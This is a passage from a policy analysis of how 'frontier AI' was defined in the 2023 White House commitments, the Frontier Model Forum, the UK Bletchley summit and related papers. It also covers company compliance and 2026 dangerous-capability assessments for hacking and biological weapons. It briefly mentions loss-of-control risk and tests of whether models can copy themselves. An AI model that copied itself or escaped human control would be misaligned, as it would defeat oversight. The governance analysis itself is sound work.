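| Some severe risks, some safe uses | An assistant that can help create vaccines but also, without strong safeguards, predict pathogens that escape them | Identity checks on customers, limits on fine-tuning, strict monitoring |
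| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reliably contain | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture by itself | No release, protection against theft, perhaps deletion |

This scheme makes the vagueness of "could" easier to accept. The developer of a model classed as frontier AI must assess it, and the assessment determines which restrictions apply. If a harmless model were wrongly included, its developer would have to do some testing but could still release it. That defence is weaker for a development licence, because the developer would need one before there was a model to assess.

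### Judging danger before the rule applies

The scheme has a circular element, which Anderljung and colleagues concede. The rule is meant to make developers find out whether their models are dangerous, but someone must first estimate how likely a model is to be dangerous to know whether the rule covers it. A developer that tests little might even benefit, since it would have less evidence that its model belongs in the category.

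One answer is to have an expert regulator keep and revise a list of dangerous capabilities. Anderljung and colleagues see a risk that the list could be too rigid for the pace of AI progress, or could grow until it burdened everyone. A legislature could limit that growth by requiring the regulator to consider factors such as the scale and probability of the harm a system would add. These estimates would be difficult and contentious. Even with a perfect list, developers could not use it to predict which training runs will produce the capabilities on it.

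For this reason, some of the 24 authors preferred to define frontier AI as development aimed at novel and broad capabilities. A regulator might identify it by checking whether a model uses more training compute than any system already deployed. A company could apply that test without first judging whether the model was dangerous. But the test is less closely tied to public safety, because it would include harmless advances and miss dangerous models that were not advances. Anderljung and colleagues expected such dangerous models to appear as developers learned which training runs produce dangerous abilities. The paper does not identify which authors preferred this definition, and Anderljung and colleagues state that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim.

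Besides a simple threshold of, say, 10²⁶ FLOP, an appendix suggests a definition that is still based on danger but avoids the circularity. The rule would cover only planned models expected to outperform the most capable broad models that testing has shown not to be sufficiently dangerous. If a covered model passed its tests, it would become the new reference point, and other developers could build models up to that level without special duties. The rule would cover fewer models as regulators learned more, without anyone rewriting the law.

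The weak point is the phrase "expected to perform worse". Suppose model A, already tested and cleared, used more compute and more data than a planned model B. B would look safe by comparison, but it could still perform better if its developer had a more efficient algorithm or better data. Anderljung and colleagues accept that B may be risky simply because it is different. A regulator would have to separate trivial differences from important ones, using technical details that companies guard closely and outsiders find hard to interpret.

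Anthropic reasoned in a similar way in 2026, though about finished models. It concluded that Claude Sonnet 5.5 stays below its higher danger thresholds because the model is less capable on most tests than Opus 5.5, which the company had already judged to be below them. This reasoning is harder to apply to Haiku 5.5, a small, fast model that is weaker overall than the company's leading models but beat Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on one part of one test, predicting the properties of RNA sequences. Anthropic decided that this did not change the result, because Haiku 5.5 struggled to use its predictions to design new sequences. A regulator deciding before training could not check this, because there would be no model to test.

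The word "shown" is also a problem. According to the argument from unexpected capabilities, no test can establish that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and a new prompting technique might reveal one in a model everyone had treated as the safe reference. The reference point also stops moving once developers reach models that fail the test, and it may stop in one field but not in another. A model can be harmless in biology but dangerous in the hands of a hacker, so a single ranking from less to more capable is inadequate.

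### Whether any model is dangerous now

The white paper's July 2023 judgement that no foundation model was yet dangerous enough no longer holds for cyberattacks, according to OpenAI. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reports that after testing Astra, OpenAI could not "rule out" that the model had reached the Critical level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on which precautions go with which capabilities. Because of that possibility, the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, making it the first model to receive that designation from the company.

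A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws and build working attacks of every severity on many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that those flaws might have been in the model's training data, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it built an attack that took over a computer when a protected browser opened a single file. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

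This is strong evidence that Astra can find flaws and exploit them. OpenAI's post gives less evidence for the other condition. It does not describe a complete attack that Astra planned from a general goal, and OpenAI relied on its own judgement to extend its findings from one browser and one operating system to "many" critical systems. Still, Astra is close to the white paper's example of unprecedented offensive skill. OpenAI released it anyway, at first limiting its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. That resembles the third row of the 2023 table, which covers models with some severe risks and some safe uses.

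The risk from chemical and biological weapons is less settled. Anthropic uses two thresholds. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make *known* weapons, and CB-2 concerns *novel* ones. In its summary of the September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having the CB-1 capability and applies matching safeguards, including real-time filters. It does this as a precaution and has not established that the model has the capability. The company wrote of Mythos 5.1, a model of similar ability, that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes the threshold.

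The evidence on beginners explains the caution. Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* summarises an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of a 2025 laboratory study in which language models did not improve novices' performance. The models often gave incorrect advice, so the novices' lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. The study predates the 2026 models, which may give better advice, so it does not show how much they would help a beginner.

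Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 does not cross the threshold for novel weapons. Expert testers found that it struggled to produce original ideas and sometimes misdescribed research because it had relied on abstracts. It also made scientific errors that users without expertise in the area failed to notice. Anthropic therefore thinks the model cannot replace scarce human experts. The margin may not be wide. In its June system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) called the same judgement much less clear than for earlier models, and thought Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

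Neither threshold quite matches the white paper's example of a *non-expert* making *new* weapons. CB-1 covers non-experts but not new weapons, while CB-2 is about replacing the rare expertise that a new weapon requires. A legislator who adopted the 2023 wording could therefore read Anthropic's results either way. Anthropic tested Haiku 5.5 less thoroughly for chemical and biological risks because it "is not at the frontier", yet treats it as meeting CB-1. Under a definition based on possible danger, a company's small, fast model may be frontier AI even though the company, using the word in its ordinary sense, says it is not.

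## Frontier AI as models beyond any yet released

On 21 July 2023, two weeks after Anderljung and colleagues published their white paper, the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had promised to take precautions with their AI models. A company could tell whether the promises covered a new model by comparing it with those already on the market, without judging whether it could be dangerous.

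The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* lists eight pledges, five of which use the words "in scope" or "within scope" to refer to a clause at the top of the list.

| Pledge | What the companies promised | Refers to the scope clause? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Have staff and outsiders attack new models to find weaknesses ("red-teaming"), including help with weapons or hacking and the ability to copy themselves | Yes |
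| 2 | Share information about risks with each other and with governments, and set up or join a forum for common standards | No |
| 3 | Protect the weights of unreleased models from hackers and disloyal staff | Yes |
| 4 | Reward outsiders who report flaws | Yes |
| 5 | Help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, for example through watermarks | Yes |
| 6 | Publish reports on new models' abilities, limits and safety tests | Yes |
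| 7 | Research harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy | No |
| 8 | Apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer, and support education about AI | No |

Under the scope clause, pledges that mention particular models apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which it describes as more powerful than any model then released, including GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for image generation, OpenAI's DALL-E 2.

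"Frontier" also appears in pledge 2, on standards for "frontier AI safety", and in pledge 8, on developing "frontier AI systems". The document defines neither phrase. In the scope clause, the frontier is the level that released models have already reached, and the pledges apply to models beyond it, so GPT-4 was at the frontier but out of scope. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a GovAI commentary, Ee and O'Brien wrote that the announcement targeted "frontier models" and used the scope clause to define the term. By that definition, GPT-4 was not a frontier model.

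### What the scope clause left out

The clause excluded every model on the market on the day of the announcement. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine told clients in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* that the commitments would apply only to the next generation of models. Meta, one of the signatories, had released its language model Llama 2 that week. Paul Scharre of CNAS noted that an uncensored version of one Llama 2 variant appeared online within a day. The clause did not cover Llama 2, which was already out, and would not have covered a successor that fell short of GPT-4. Pledge 3 would not have applied either, because it protects only unreleased weights.

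The White House clause also excluded any new model that only equalled the best one already released. Tim Fist, also of CNAS, pointed this out in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a set of comments on the announcement. If a rival had released an exact equal of GPT-4 in August 2023, pledge 6 would not have called for a public safety report on it. This exclusion has some logic, as it did when Shevlane and colleagues left near-replicas of well-studied models out of their definition, but a model's release does not show that it is safe. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested a comparison with the best models that testing had *shown* not to be sufficiently dangerous, whereas the White House clause used the best models released. If a company releases a dangerous model, the threshold rises to that model's level,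 and a rival can then release an equally dangerous one without coming into scope.

The clause does not specify how to decide whether one model is "overall more powerful" than another, or who decides. As with the average in Shevlane and colleagues' definition, the result depends on which tests count, and here the result determines whether a developer has to bring in outside experts. In practice, each company judged its own models. Because the clause compares them only with released models, a company could at least run the same tests on its rivals' models, which it could not do with models still inside their laboratories.

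The word "current" is also ambiguous. If it refers to July 2023, the threshold stays at GPT-4's level, and the pledges now cover even small, cheap models that have since overtaken GPT-4. If the threshold moves with the market, the pledges cover only models stronger than any yet released. A company could then train such a model and guard its weights as pledge 3 requires. If a rival released a better one, the first company's model would drop out of scope, possibly before anyone outside the company had seen it.

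The changing threshold also causes a problem after a model is released. Under Pledge 4, the signatories offer rewards for finding flaws in "systems within scope", but a released model cannot be more powerful than every released model, because it is one of them. The sensible solution is to compare a model with the other models available on the day of its release and let it keep its status afterwards. The signatories probably meant this, though the clause does not include it.

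DALL-E 2 is the only model on the list that is not a language model. The others mainly produce text, while the watermarking in pledge 5 applies only to sound and images. Without a separate benchmark for image generators, a company could have argued that no image model, however good, was "overall more powerful" than GPT-4. Because DALL-E 2 is listed, a better image generator is in scope, even though it would not help someone make a weapon. An advanced protein model like AlphaFold is probably out of scope, since it is unclear which of the named models it could be compared with. Fist thought that narrow models would fall outside the commitments.

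Fist thought this limited scope was necessary to get any agreement. The seven companies included most of those with the skill and supercomputers to build frontier models, so the White House could gather nearly the whole group in one room. Far more people can build narrow systems, and Fist thought getting promises from all of them would be nearly impossible.

Pledges 2, 7 and 8 do not depend on the scope clause, so they applied at once, whichever models a company had. They are also among the least specific. In pledge 7 the companies "commit generally" to advancing privacy and protecting children, with no standard for judging when they had done so. The more concrete duties, such as outside testing and published reports, are in the pledges that did not yet apply to any model on the market. Ee and O'Brien noted that even there the companies did not say how red-teaming results would affect a decision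 to release a model, or when they would publish a model's weights.

### A different yardstick in September

Eight more companies made the commitments on 12 September 2023. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) names them as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Their version of the commitments, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), has the same eight pledges but a new scope clause, which limits them to generative models that are stronger overall than the signing company's "current most advanced model".

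The September clause therefore compared new models with each company's own best model instead of the industry's best. This would have made little difference to OpenAI, whose best model was also the industry's. It mattered much more to a company like Salesforce, which under the July clause could have released language models without producing any safety reports, as long as none of them was stronger than GPT-4. Under the September clause, Salesforce had to produce a report whenever it released a significant new model stronger than its own previous best.

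The September test is easier to apply, since a company can compare two of its own models without guessing about anyone else's. But it has little to do with the frontier. A modest model is in scope if its developer's previous model was worse, while a company with no earlier model could argue that its first is out of scope, even if it is the best in the world. The word "frontier" disappeared from the scope clause but stayed in pledges 2 and 8, still without a definition.

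Other changes in the September text compensate for its wider reach. Companies have to test for weapons and hacking risks only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", so a customer-service model, for example, does not need to be tested by biologists. A new sentence in the introduction recognises that companies' responsibilities depend on their part in developing AI.

Neither clause covers a developer's second-best model. A small, fast version of a company's leading model does not surpass that model or the industry's best, even if it can do nearly everything the larger one can.

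It is unclear whether the September wording also replaced the July wording for the first seven companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) says the September wording modified the commitments' scope. But the July companies had agreed to the earlier clause, and journalists were still judging Google by something close to it in 2025. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

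### The Frontier Model Forum

On 26 July 2023, five days after the first announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the safe development of frontier models. In a joint statement, which Google published as *Frontier Model Forum*, the companies said they aimed to advance safety research, identify good practice, share knowledge about risks with governments and academics, and support uses of AI that benefit society.

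The Forum defined frontier models as large machine-learning models that "exceed the capabilities currently present" in the best existing models and can do many different kinds of task. The second condition, which the White House clause lacks, rules out image generators such as DALL-E 2. The first is even stricter than the White House's version because it compares a model with all existing models, including unreleased ones.

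Membership was open to organisations that "develop and deploy" frontier models "as defined by the Forum". Read strictly, nobody qualified, because a deployed model is itself an existing model and cannot exceed the most advanced existing models. The founders presumably meant that a model should exceed existing models when it is released. Even then, if Fist was right that GPT-4 was the best general-purpose system of the day, Anthropic and Google would have struggled to qualify, because Claude 2 and PaLM 2 came out after GPT-4. The British government avoided this problem a few months later by including models that match the best as well as those that exceed them.

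The definition excluded every model already released. This did no practical harm at the Frontier Model Forum, because its four founders did not have to apply for membership. A regulator would have had trouble using it, because a company facing fines would have pointed out that the definition did not describe any model it had ever sold.

The Forum may have been created to fulfil pledge 2, in which the companies had promised to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for shared safety standards. The founders did not mention the White House commitments in their statement, but the timing suggests a connection, and the Forum's fourth aim uses the same examples as pledge 8, in the same words: climate change, early cancer detection and cyber threats. Four large companies are unlikely to have created a joint body in the five days between the two announcements, so they were probably planning it while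 they negotiated the pledges. Ee and O'Brien thought the Forum lent weight to the commitments, and noted that three of the seven signatories, Amazon, Meta and Inflection, were not members.

Under the pledge, a company could join an existing organisation rather than set up a new one. Its example of a shared standard was the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Wang and colleagues credited all sixteen signatories with joining a forum because they all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST.

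The Forum matters more for the other half of pledge 2, the exchange of information about dangers. Wang and colleagues found evidence that seven companies belonged to a body that shares such information, and six of those were the Forum's members at the end of 2024. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists the kinds of information involved, including ways around a model's safeguards and abilities that could cause large-scale harm, both of which pledge 2 mentions. Pledge 2 also promises sharing with governments, but Wang and colleagues credited only OpenAI and Anthropic for this, because they had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. The Forum was therefore a good response to pledge 2 for sharing among its own members.

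### A year's grace

Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum in May 2024. The Forum announced that each had been required to show that it was "actively building toward or deploying" frontier models, which is easier to show than having developed and deployed one. By that September, the Forum had also redefined a frontier model, for membership purposes, as a general-purpose model that outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months".

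Suppose a company released a model in December 2023 that was weaker than GPT-4 but stronger than every model from 2022 or earlier. It would have counted as frontier at first, because OpenAI had released GPT-4 only nine months before and GPT-4 was not yet part of the comparison. It would have lost that status in March 2024, when GPT-4 had been out for a year and became part of the comparison.

The definition compares a model only with "other" models, so GPT-4 did not have to outperform itself to qualify. In general, a model stays at the frontier until a better one has been in wide use for a year. This resolves the 2023 puzzle of how a model could still count as frontier AI after its release, and it allows the category to include close followers as well as the leader.

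The Forum says that it made the definition "intentionally more expansive" than the state of the art so that more organisations able to contribute to its work could take part. This is a sensible reason for a membership body, which gains when more companies pay fees and exchange warnings, but it would not be good enough for a legislature, because each extra model that a legal definition covers adds duties for a company and work for a regulator. The Forum uses the twelve-month test only for membership, and continues to use "frontier AI" more loosely for state-of-the-art models.

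Some terms in the new definition are open to argument. A model can qualify by outperforming its rivals on either ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk abilities, so one that is unremarkable in general but unusually good at hacking might count. This makes danger part of the definition again, but only relative to other models. A model could beat every older model on a weapons test and still be of no use to anyone trying to make a weapon. The Forum also does not explain "widely deployed". If a company offers its best model only to selected customers for two years, the twelve-month period may not start during that time, and weaker models will keep their frontier status.

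The rules for joining also changed, so that an applicant's safety record and money now matter as well as whether it has a frontier model. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, a company needs "the expertise and resources to develop or deploy at scale" frontier models. It must also publicly acknowledge that such models carry risks, show that its safety reviews may delay or stop a release, and help fund the Forum for at least three years.

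### Whether the companies kept their promises

A year after the first pledges, journalists and campaigners found that companies had partly kept them. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI laboratories, said that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, though often weakly. OpenAI's reward scheme for reporting flaws excluded problems with the models themselves. Stein-Perlman thought pledge 4 was worded so loosely that a scheme excluding many problems with models arguably complied with it. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, an ability that pledge 1 mentions. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which might be a first step towards self-copying.

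Wang and colleagues checked more systematically. They divided the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats, and searched for public evidence on all 16 signatories up to the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored every company independently and agreed on about three-quarters of the answers. The whole group settled the rest by discussion.

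OpenAI scored highest with 83%, Apple lowest with 13%, and the average was 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the first six places. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. These differences do not show that signing early or joining the Forum made a company behave better. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already fitted the July group's business. The commitments were written for companies that train very large models, and the Forum is made up of such companies.

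Companies scored lowest on pledge 3, protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues put the average at 17% in their abstract and about 23% in their results. The difference is entirely due to Palantir, which gets none of the three points in one version and all three in the other. At least ten of the sixteen companies had no public evidence of doing anything the pledge requires.

These scores measure disclosure. Only pledge 6 commits the companies to publishing reports on their models, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its weights. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that companies could still reveal more without weakening their security, since each security indicator had been met publicly by at least one company.

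The scoring also doesn't account for the scope clause. Wang and colleagues assessed each company's flagship model without asking whether it was stronger than the industry's best or the company's previous best. Adobe, for example, scored zero for red-teaming, but it would have broken pledge 1 only if it had released a model within scope. Wang and colleagues also treated pledges that hardly apply to a company inconsistently. Companies that make no sound or image models received full marks for watermarking, which helped raise the average for that pledge to 92%, while companies that largely do not develop models could score zero for failing to protect weights. Wang and colleagues attribute the underlying problem to using one list for very different companies, and recommend fitting future commitments to each company or its role in the supply chain.

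Companies cannot use weak models as an excuse for failing to meet the pledges outside the scope clause. None of the sixteen received credit for helping citizens understand AI, part of pledge 8, and only Google and Inflection received credit for empowering their trust and safety teams, part of pledge 7. But the pledges are worded so vaguely that other scorers might have given more credit.

Assessors reached different results. Stein-Perlman faulted OpenAI's reward scheme in mid-2024, while Wang and colleagues, using evidence up to December 2024, gave OpenAI full marks for third-party reporting. OpenAI may have improved the scheme in between, or the assessors may have interpreted the pledge differently.

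The most public dispute was over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released as a "preview" in spring 2025 without a safety report. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) interpreted pledge 6 as covering major models stronger than the state of the art at release, and concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly in scope. The September clause would probably have covered it too, if it was better than Google's earlier models. Google published a short report three weeks after the release and promised a fuller one with the final version. In Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published*, a Google spokesperson called any suggestion that the company had broken its commitments "inaccurate".

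Google could defend itself on the wording of Pledge 6, which requires reports on significant new public releases but sets no deadline, and a company can claim that a preview is not yet a full release. This defence is weak because the pledge was meant to tell users about the limits of the systems they were using, and people were already using the preview. The argument continued into August. According to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), Google DeepMind said then that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that outside testers had checked the model.

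Nobody has established how much of this the companies would have done without the pledges. They have commercial reasons to test their products and to guard weights that cost tens of millions of dollars to produce. On the first anniversary, *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. The Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* summarises the results as progress on red-teaming and watermarks, but no clear sign of what the commitments themselves had changed.

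### Whether the promises still stand

The companies said they intended the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". President Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but Wang and colleagues point out that this did not undo the companies' promises. However, Prem Trivedi of New America's Open Technology Institute told FedScoop that he expected the new administration to put much less pressure on companies to be open about their models.

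Anthropic removed the commitments from its website around the beginning of March 2025. OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* credits a watchdog group, The Midas Project, with noticing the removal. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said it was unintentional. "We continue to follow the White House Voluntary Commitments," he wrote in a reply reported by People of Color in Tech (2025).

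The commitments have no enforcement terms. Davis Wright Tremaine suggested that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could enforce them indirectly, because it can act against deceptive business practices and has treated broken public promises as deceptive. To bring such a case over a missing safety report, the agency would first have to prove that the commitments covered the model, which would mean deciding what "overall more powerful" means.

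The expiry clause also leaves unclear whether the new state laws end the commitments, because it does not specify whose regulations would do so or how much of the eight pledges they would have to cover. A company could argue that a state law on frontier models has replaced its promises, even though the law may not cover watermarks or cancer research. It could also argue that only a federal law would replace them, and that it remains bound by its unenforceable promises until Congress passes one.

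## Frontier AI as models that match or exceed the best

On 7 September 2023 the British government applied the term "frontier AI" to models that could be dangerous. On 25 September, in a briefing for the Bletchley summit, it instead applied the term to models at least as capable as the best then available.

### From the Foundation Model Taskforce to the Frontier AI Taskforce

The UK government's first interest in these models was mainly economic. In April 2023, ministers promised in *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* that a Foundation Model Taskforce would give Britain "sovereign capabilities" in the technology and spread its use. They planned to spend the £100 million on infrastructure and on buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. They cited research suggesting that wide adoption could triple national productivity growth. The announcement did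 not use the word "frontier", and it presented safety mostly as a way to help businesses and the public trust the models.

In June the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair of what was still called the Foundation Model Taskforce. By then it wanted the taskforce to lead "vital AI safety research", according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*.

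Hogarth announced the new name in a progress report on 7 September. There, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) warned that a system approaching human skill at writing software could increase the threat of cyberattacks, and that one better at modelling biology could worsen biological threats. Hogarth wanted a neutral body to test for such abilities, because otherwise AI companies would be "marking their own homework". He gave these "frontier risks" as the reason for the new name but did not define the term.

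The government did define it that day, as foundation models that "could have dangerous capabilities". UKTN (2023) quoted this wording, which closely follows GovAI's July post. The definition suited a testing team, whose job was to find out which models had such capabilities. Twelve days later, in the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), a minister described its work slightly differently. He wrote that the new name acknowledged the team's role in evaluating risk at the frontier "and systems which could pose significant risks to public safety and global security". The "and" leaves it unclear whether frontier systems and dangerous systems are the same thing.

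### The summit's definition

The UK government's short introduction to its summit, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". This definition does not require a model to be dangerous. On the day the government published it, O'Callaghan's (2023) newspaper article *UK sets up Frontier Taskforce to tackle AI's threats* still used the danger-based definition to explain the taskforce's name.

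The government explained its wording only by saying that it built on "existing definitions used by various civil society and corporate actors", which it did not name. The Frontier Model Forum's July definition is the closest to the government's. It covers models that exceed the capabilities "currently present" in the best existing ones. British officials probably started from that definition and added "match".

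They did not explain why they had dropped the danger condition. One plausible reason is that the summit's first objective was a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI, and a danger-based definition would have required delegates to agree on which models could be dangerous before they had discussed those risks. The comparison let them agree on the models first. It was also easier for companies to accept, since no developer had to concede that its product might threaten public safety.

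The government still held the summit because of AI's possible dangers. The introduction warns that models many times more powerful might appear soon, and its other premises are much the same as those of the July white paper. But the government defined frontier AI by capability rather than by possible danger, as the white paper had, because it assumed that the most capable models were the most likely to be dangerous.

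### What "match" changes

The July definitions covered only models better than existing ones, which is why the White House pledges did not apply to GPT-4. The British definition also included models that matched the best available, so it covered GPT-4 and any rival model that equalled it. This meant that the summit could discuss products people were already using, and that a company could not avoid attention by only matching the leading model.

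The definition is less clear about how close a match has to be. *Frontier AI: capabilities and risks* (2023), the government's discussion paper for the summit, lists the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard as examples. The free version of ChatGPT then ran on GPT-3.5, and the paper calls the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 substantial. GPT-3.5 scored below most people on calculus questions, while GPT-4 scored around the human median. If "match" means "equal", GPT-3.5 was not frontier AI, and it is doubtful that Bard's model was. Officials seem to have meant something looser, such as being in the same class as the best model, but they offered no way to tell which models belong in that class.

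The result also depends on how testers use the models. The discussion paper lists better prompts, tools and "scaffolds" as cheap ways to get more out of a finished model. A scaffold is a program that makes the model plan a task and carry out the steps one by one. An older model with a good scaffold might therefore match a newer model without one. A regulator would have to decide whether to compare the models alone or the products that companies build from them.

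British officials did not agree on whether any existing model qualified as frontier AI. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023), which the Government Office for Science prepared as an annex to the discussion paper, adopts "the government's chosen definition" in its opening lines. It then lists improvements that future systems will need in order to "fully meet the definition of Frontier AI", including better memory, planning and accuracy, and more ability to act without supervision. This conflicts with the definition's wording, since the best models of October 2023 necessarily matched the best models available at the time. The annex apparently treats "highly capable general-purpose" as a fixed standard that no model had yet reached.

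Neither document was government policy, so the disagreement had no practical effect. If the same disagreement had appeared in a law, a company could have cited the annex to argue that the rules did not yet apply to anyone.

### The risks the summit covered

The government gave the summit a wider scope than its definition of frontier AI. According to the introduction, certain harms are most likely at the frontier or, in a few cases, in "very specific narrow systems". The summit therefore covered dangerous narrow models as well as leading general-purpose ones.

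The government said it included narrow AI because nobody could be sure how general the riskiest future systems would be, and because a general model might use narrow ones as tools. A chatbot that could not design a protein itself might send the request to a program that could. The discussion paper is stricter and excludes AlphaFold, the Go-playing program AlphaGo and the image generator DALL-E 3 because they cannot perform a wide enough variety of tasks. The White House had included DALL-E 3's predecessor in its list of models that set the frontier.

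The government chose to focus the summit on two of the harms these systems might cause. The first was misuse, such as using a model to help with a biological attack or a cyberattack, or to interfere with critical systems. The second was loss of control, meaning harm from advanced systems whose behaviour departs from what people want and intend.

The UK government left misinformation, discrimination and mass automation to other forums. It said existing international processes and each country's domestic work were the best places to deal with them, and it did not want to duplicate that work. It mentioned the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe, the G7's Hiroshima process and its own white paper on AI regulation. It also wanted to keep the meeting small, with around 100 people over two days.

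This is a reasonable way to divide up work, but it does not follow from the definition of frontier AI. GPT-4 can discriminate against job applicants as well as help hackers, and the introduction acknowledges that wider societal risks arise from AI "both at the frontier and not". The government had made separate choices about which models and which harms to focus on, but because it announced them together, "frontier AI safety" came to suggest misuse and loss of control in particular. Critics of the summit objected mainly to that emphasis.

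Other official papers covered more than the two risks. According to the annex, future frontier AI is expected to spread more misinformation and make more biased decisions, as well as make cyberattacks easier. Two days after the annex was published, another government paper listed "societal harms" alongside misuse and loss of control among the risks the summit would address.

### A menu for a few companies

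The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) was the first paper in which officials used the category to suggest what particular companies should do. It repeats the summit's definition and adds that a "frontier AI organisation" is one that develops such models. It separately defines dangerous capabilities as an AI system's abilities to cause significant harm through misuse or accident.

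It then describes nine kinds of safety practice, six of which came from the White House pledges. The additions include checking training data for material that could give a model dangerous abilities and watching for misuse after release.

The most demanding is "responsible capability scaling". A company decides in advance what level of risk it would find unacceptable, such as a significant increase in cyberattacks, and describes test results that would show a model had reached it. It also commits to specific precautions at each level, and prepares to pause development or release if those precautions are not ready. Whether a company should have such a policy depends on how its models compare with others, and what it does under the policy depends on evidence of danger. This avoids much of the circularity in the July white paper, because a developer can learn that it should be testing without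 first judging whether its model is dangerous.

The government wanted these risk thresholds to be specific enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. Its own definition of frontier AI was not that specific. But the government was not writing rules. It called the paper a "potential menu" for a very small number of organisations, and said it was not suggesting or mandating any particular combination of practices.

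In practice, officials used "frontier AI organisation" as a name for companies they already had in mind, and did not need the definition to find them. In September the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies. According to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, they did so on 27 October, the day the menu appeared. They were the same seven companies that had made the first White House pledges, with Google DeepMind in place of Google. Probably not all of them had a model that matched GPT-4.

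### The Bletchley Declaration

The European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November. Its one-sentence definition of frontier AI resembles the one in the summit introduction but puts narrow AI in a different place.

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) places "particular safety risks" at the frontier of AI, which it explains as highly capable general-purpose models that "could perform a wide variety of tasks". Between dashes, it adds "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". The definition ends with the familiar condition, "which match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models".

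It is unclear what "which" refers to. If the words between the dashes are an aside, only general-purpose models have to match or exceed today's most advanced models, and a narrow system is frontier AI whenever it is "relevant" and could cause harm. The drug-discovery system that generated 40,000 toxic molecules would then qualify, even if it was years behind the best systems of its kind. If the condition also applies to narrow AI, that system would have to match or exceed today's most advanced models, and the sentence does not specify which ones. Comparing it with GPT-4, which is built for language, would be of little use to a regulator. Comparing it with the best chemistry systems would make more sense, but the definition does not call for that.

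The sentence more naturally means that the frontier consists of both kinds of system. It can also be read as placing narrow AI outside the frontier, as a separate source of the same risks. The summit introduction had treated narrow AI this way, and the British drafters probably meant the same here, though this reading fits the grammar least well.

The wording also changed slightly, from models that "can" perform many tasks in the introduction to models that "could" in the Declaration. Read generously, "could" includes a model that nobody has yet adapted to those tasks. The countries return to danger later in the Declaration, where they assign a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety to developers of frontier capabilities, and especially of systems that are "unusually powerful and potentially harmful". That phrase would be redundant if every frontier system were potentially harmful.

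The list of risks is also a compromise. It starts with misuse and loss of control, which concerned the countries most in cybersecurity and biotechnology, but the countries added that frontier AI may amplify disinformation. They also affirmed the need to address bias, privacy and human rights, without tying those issues to frontier AI.

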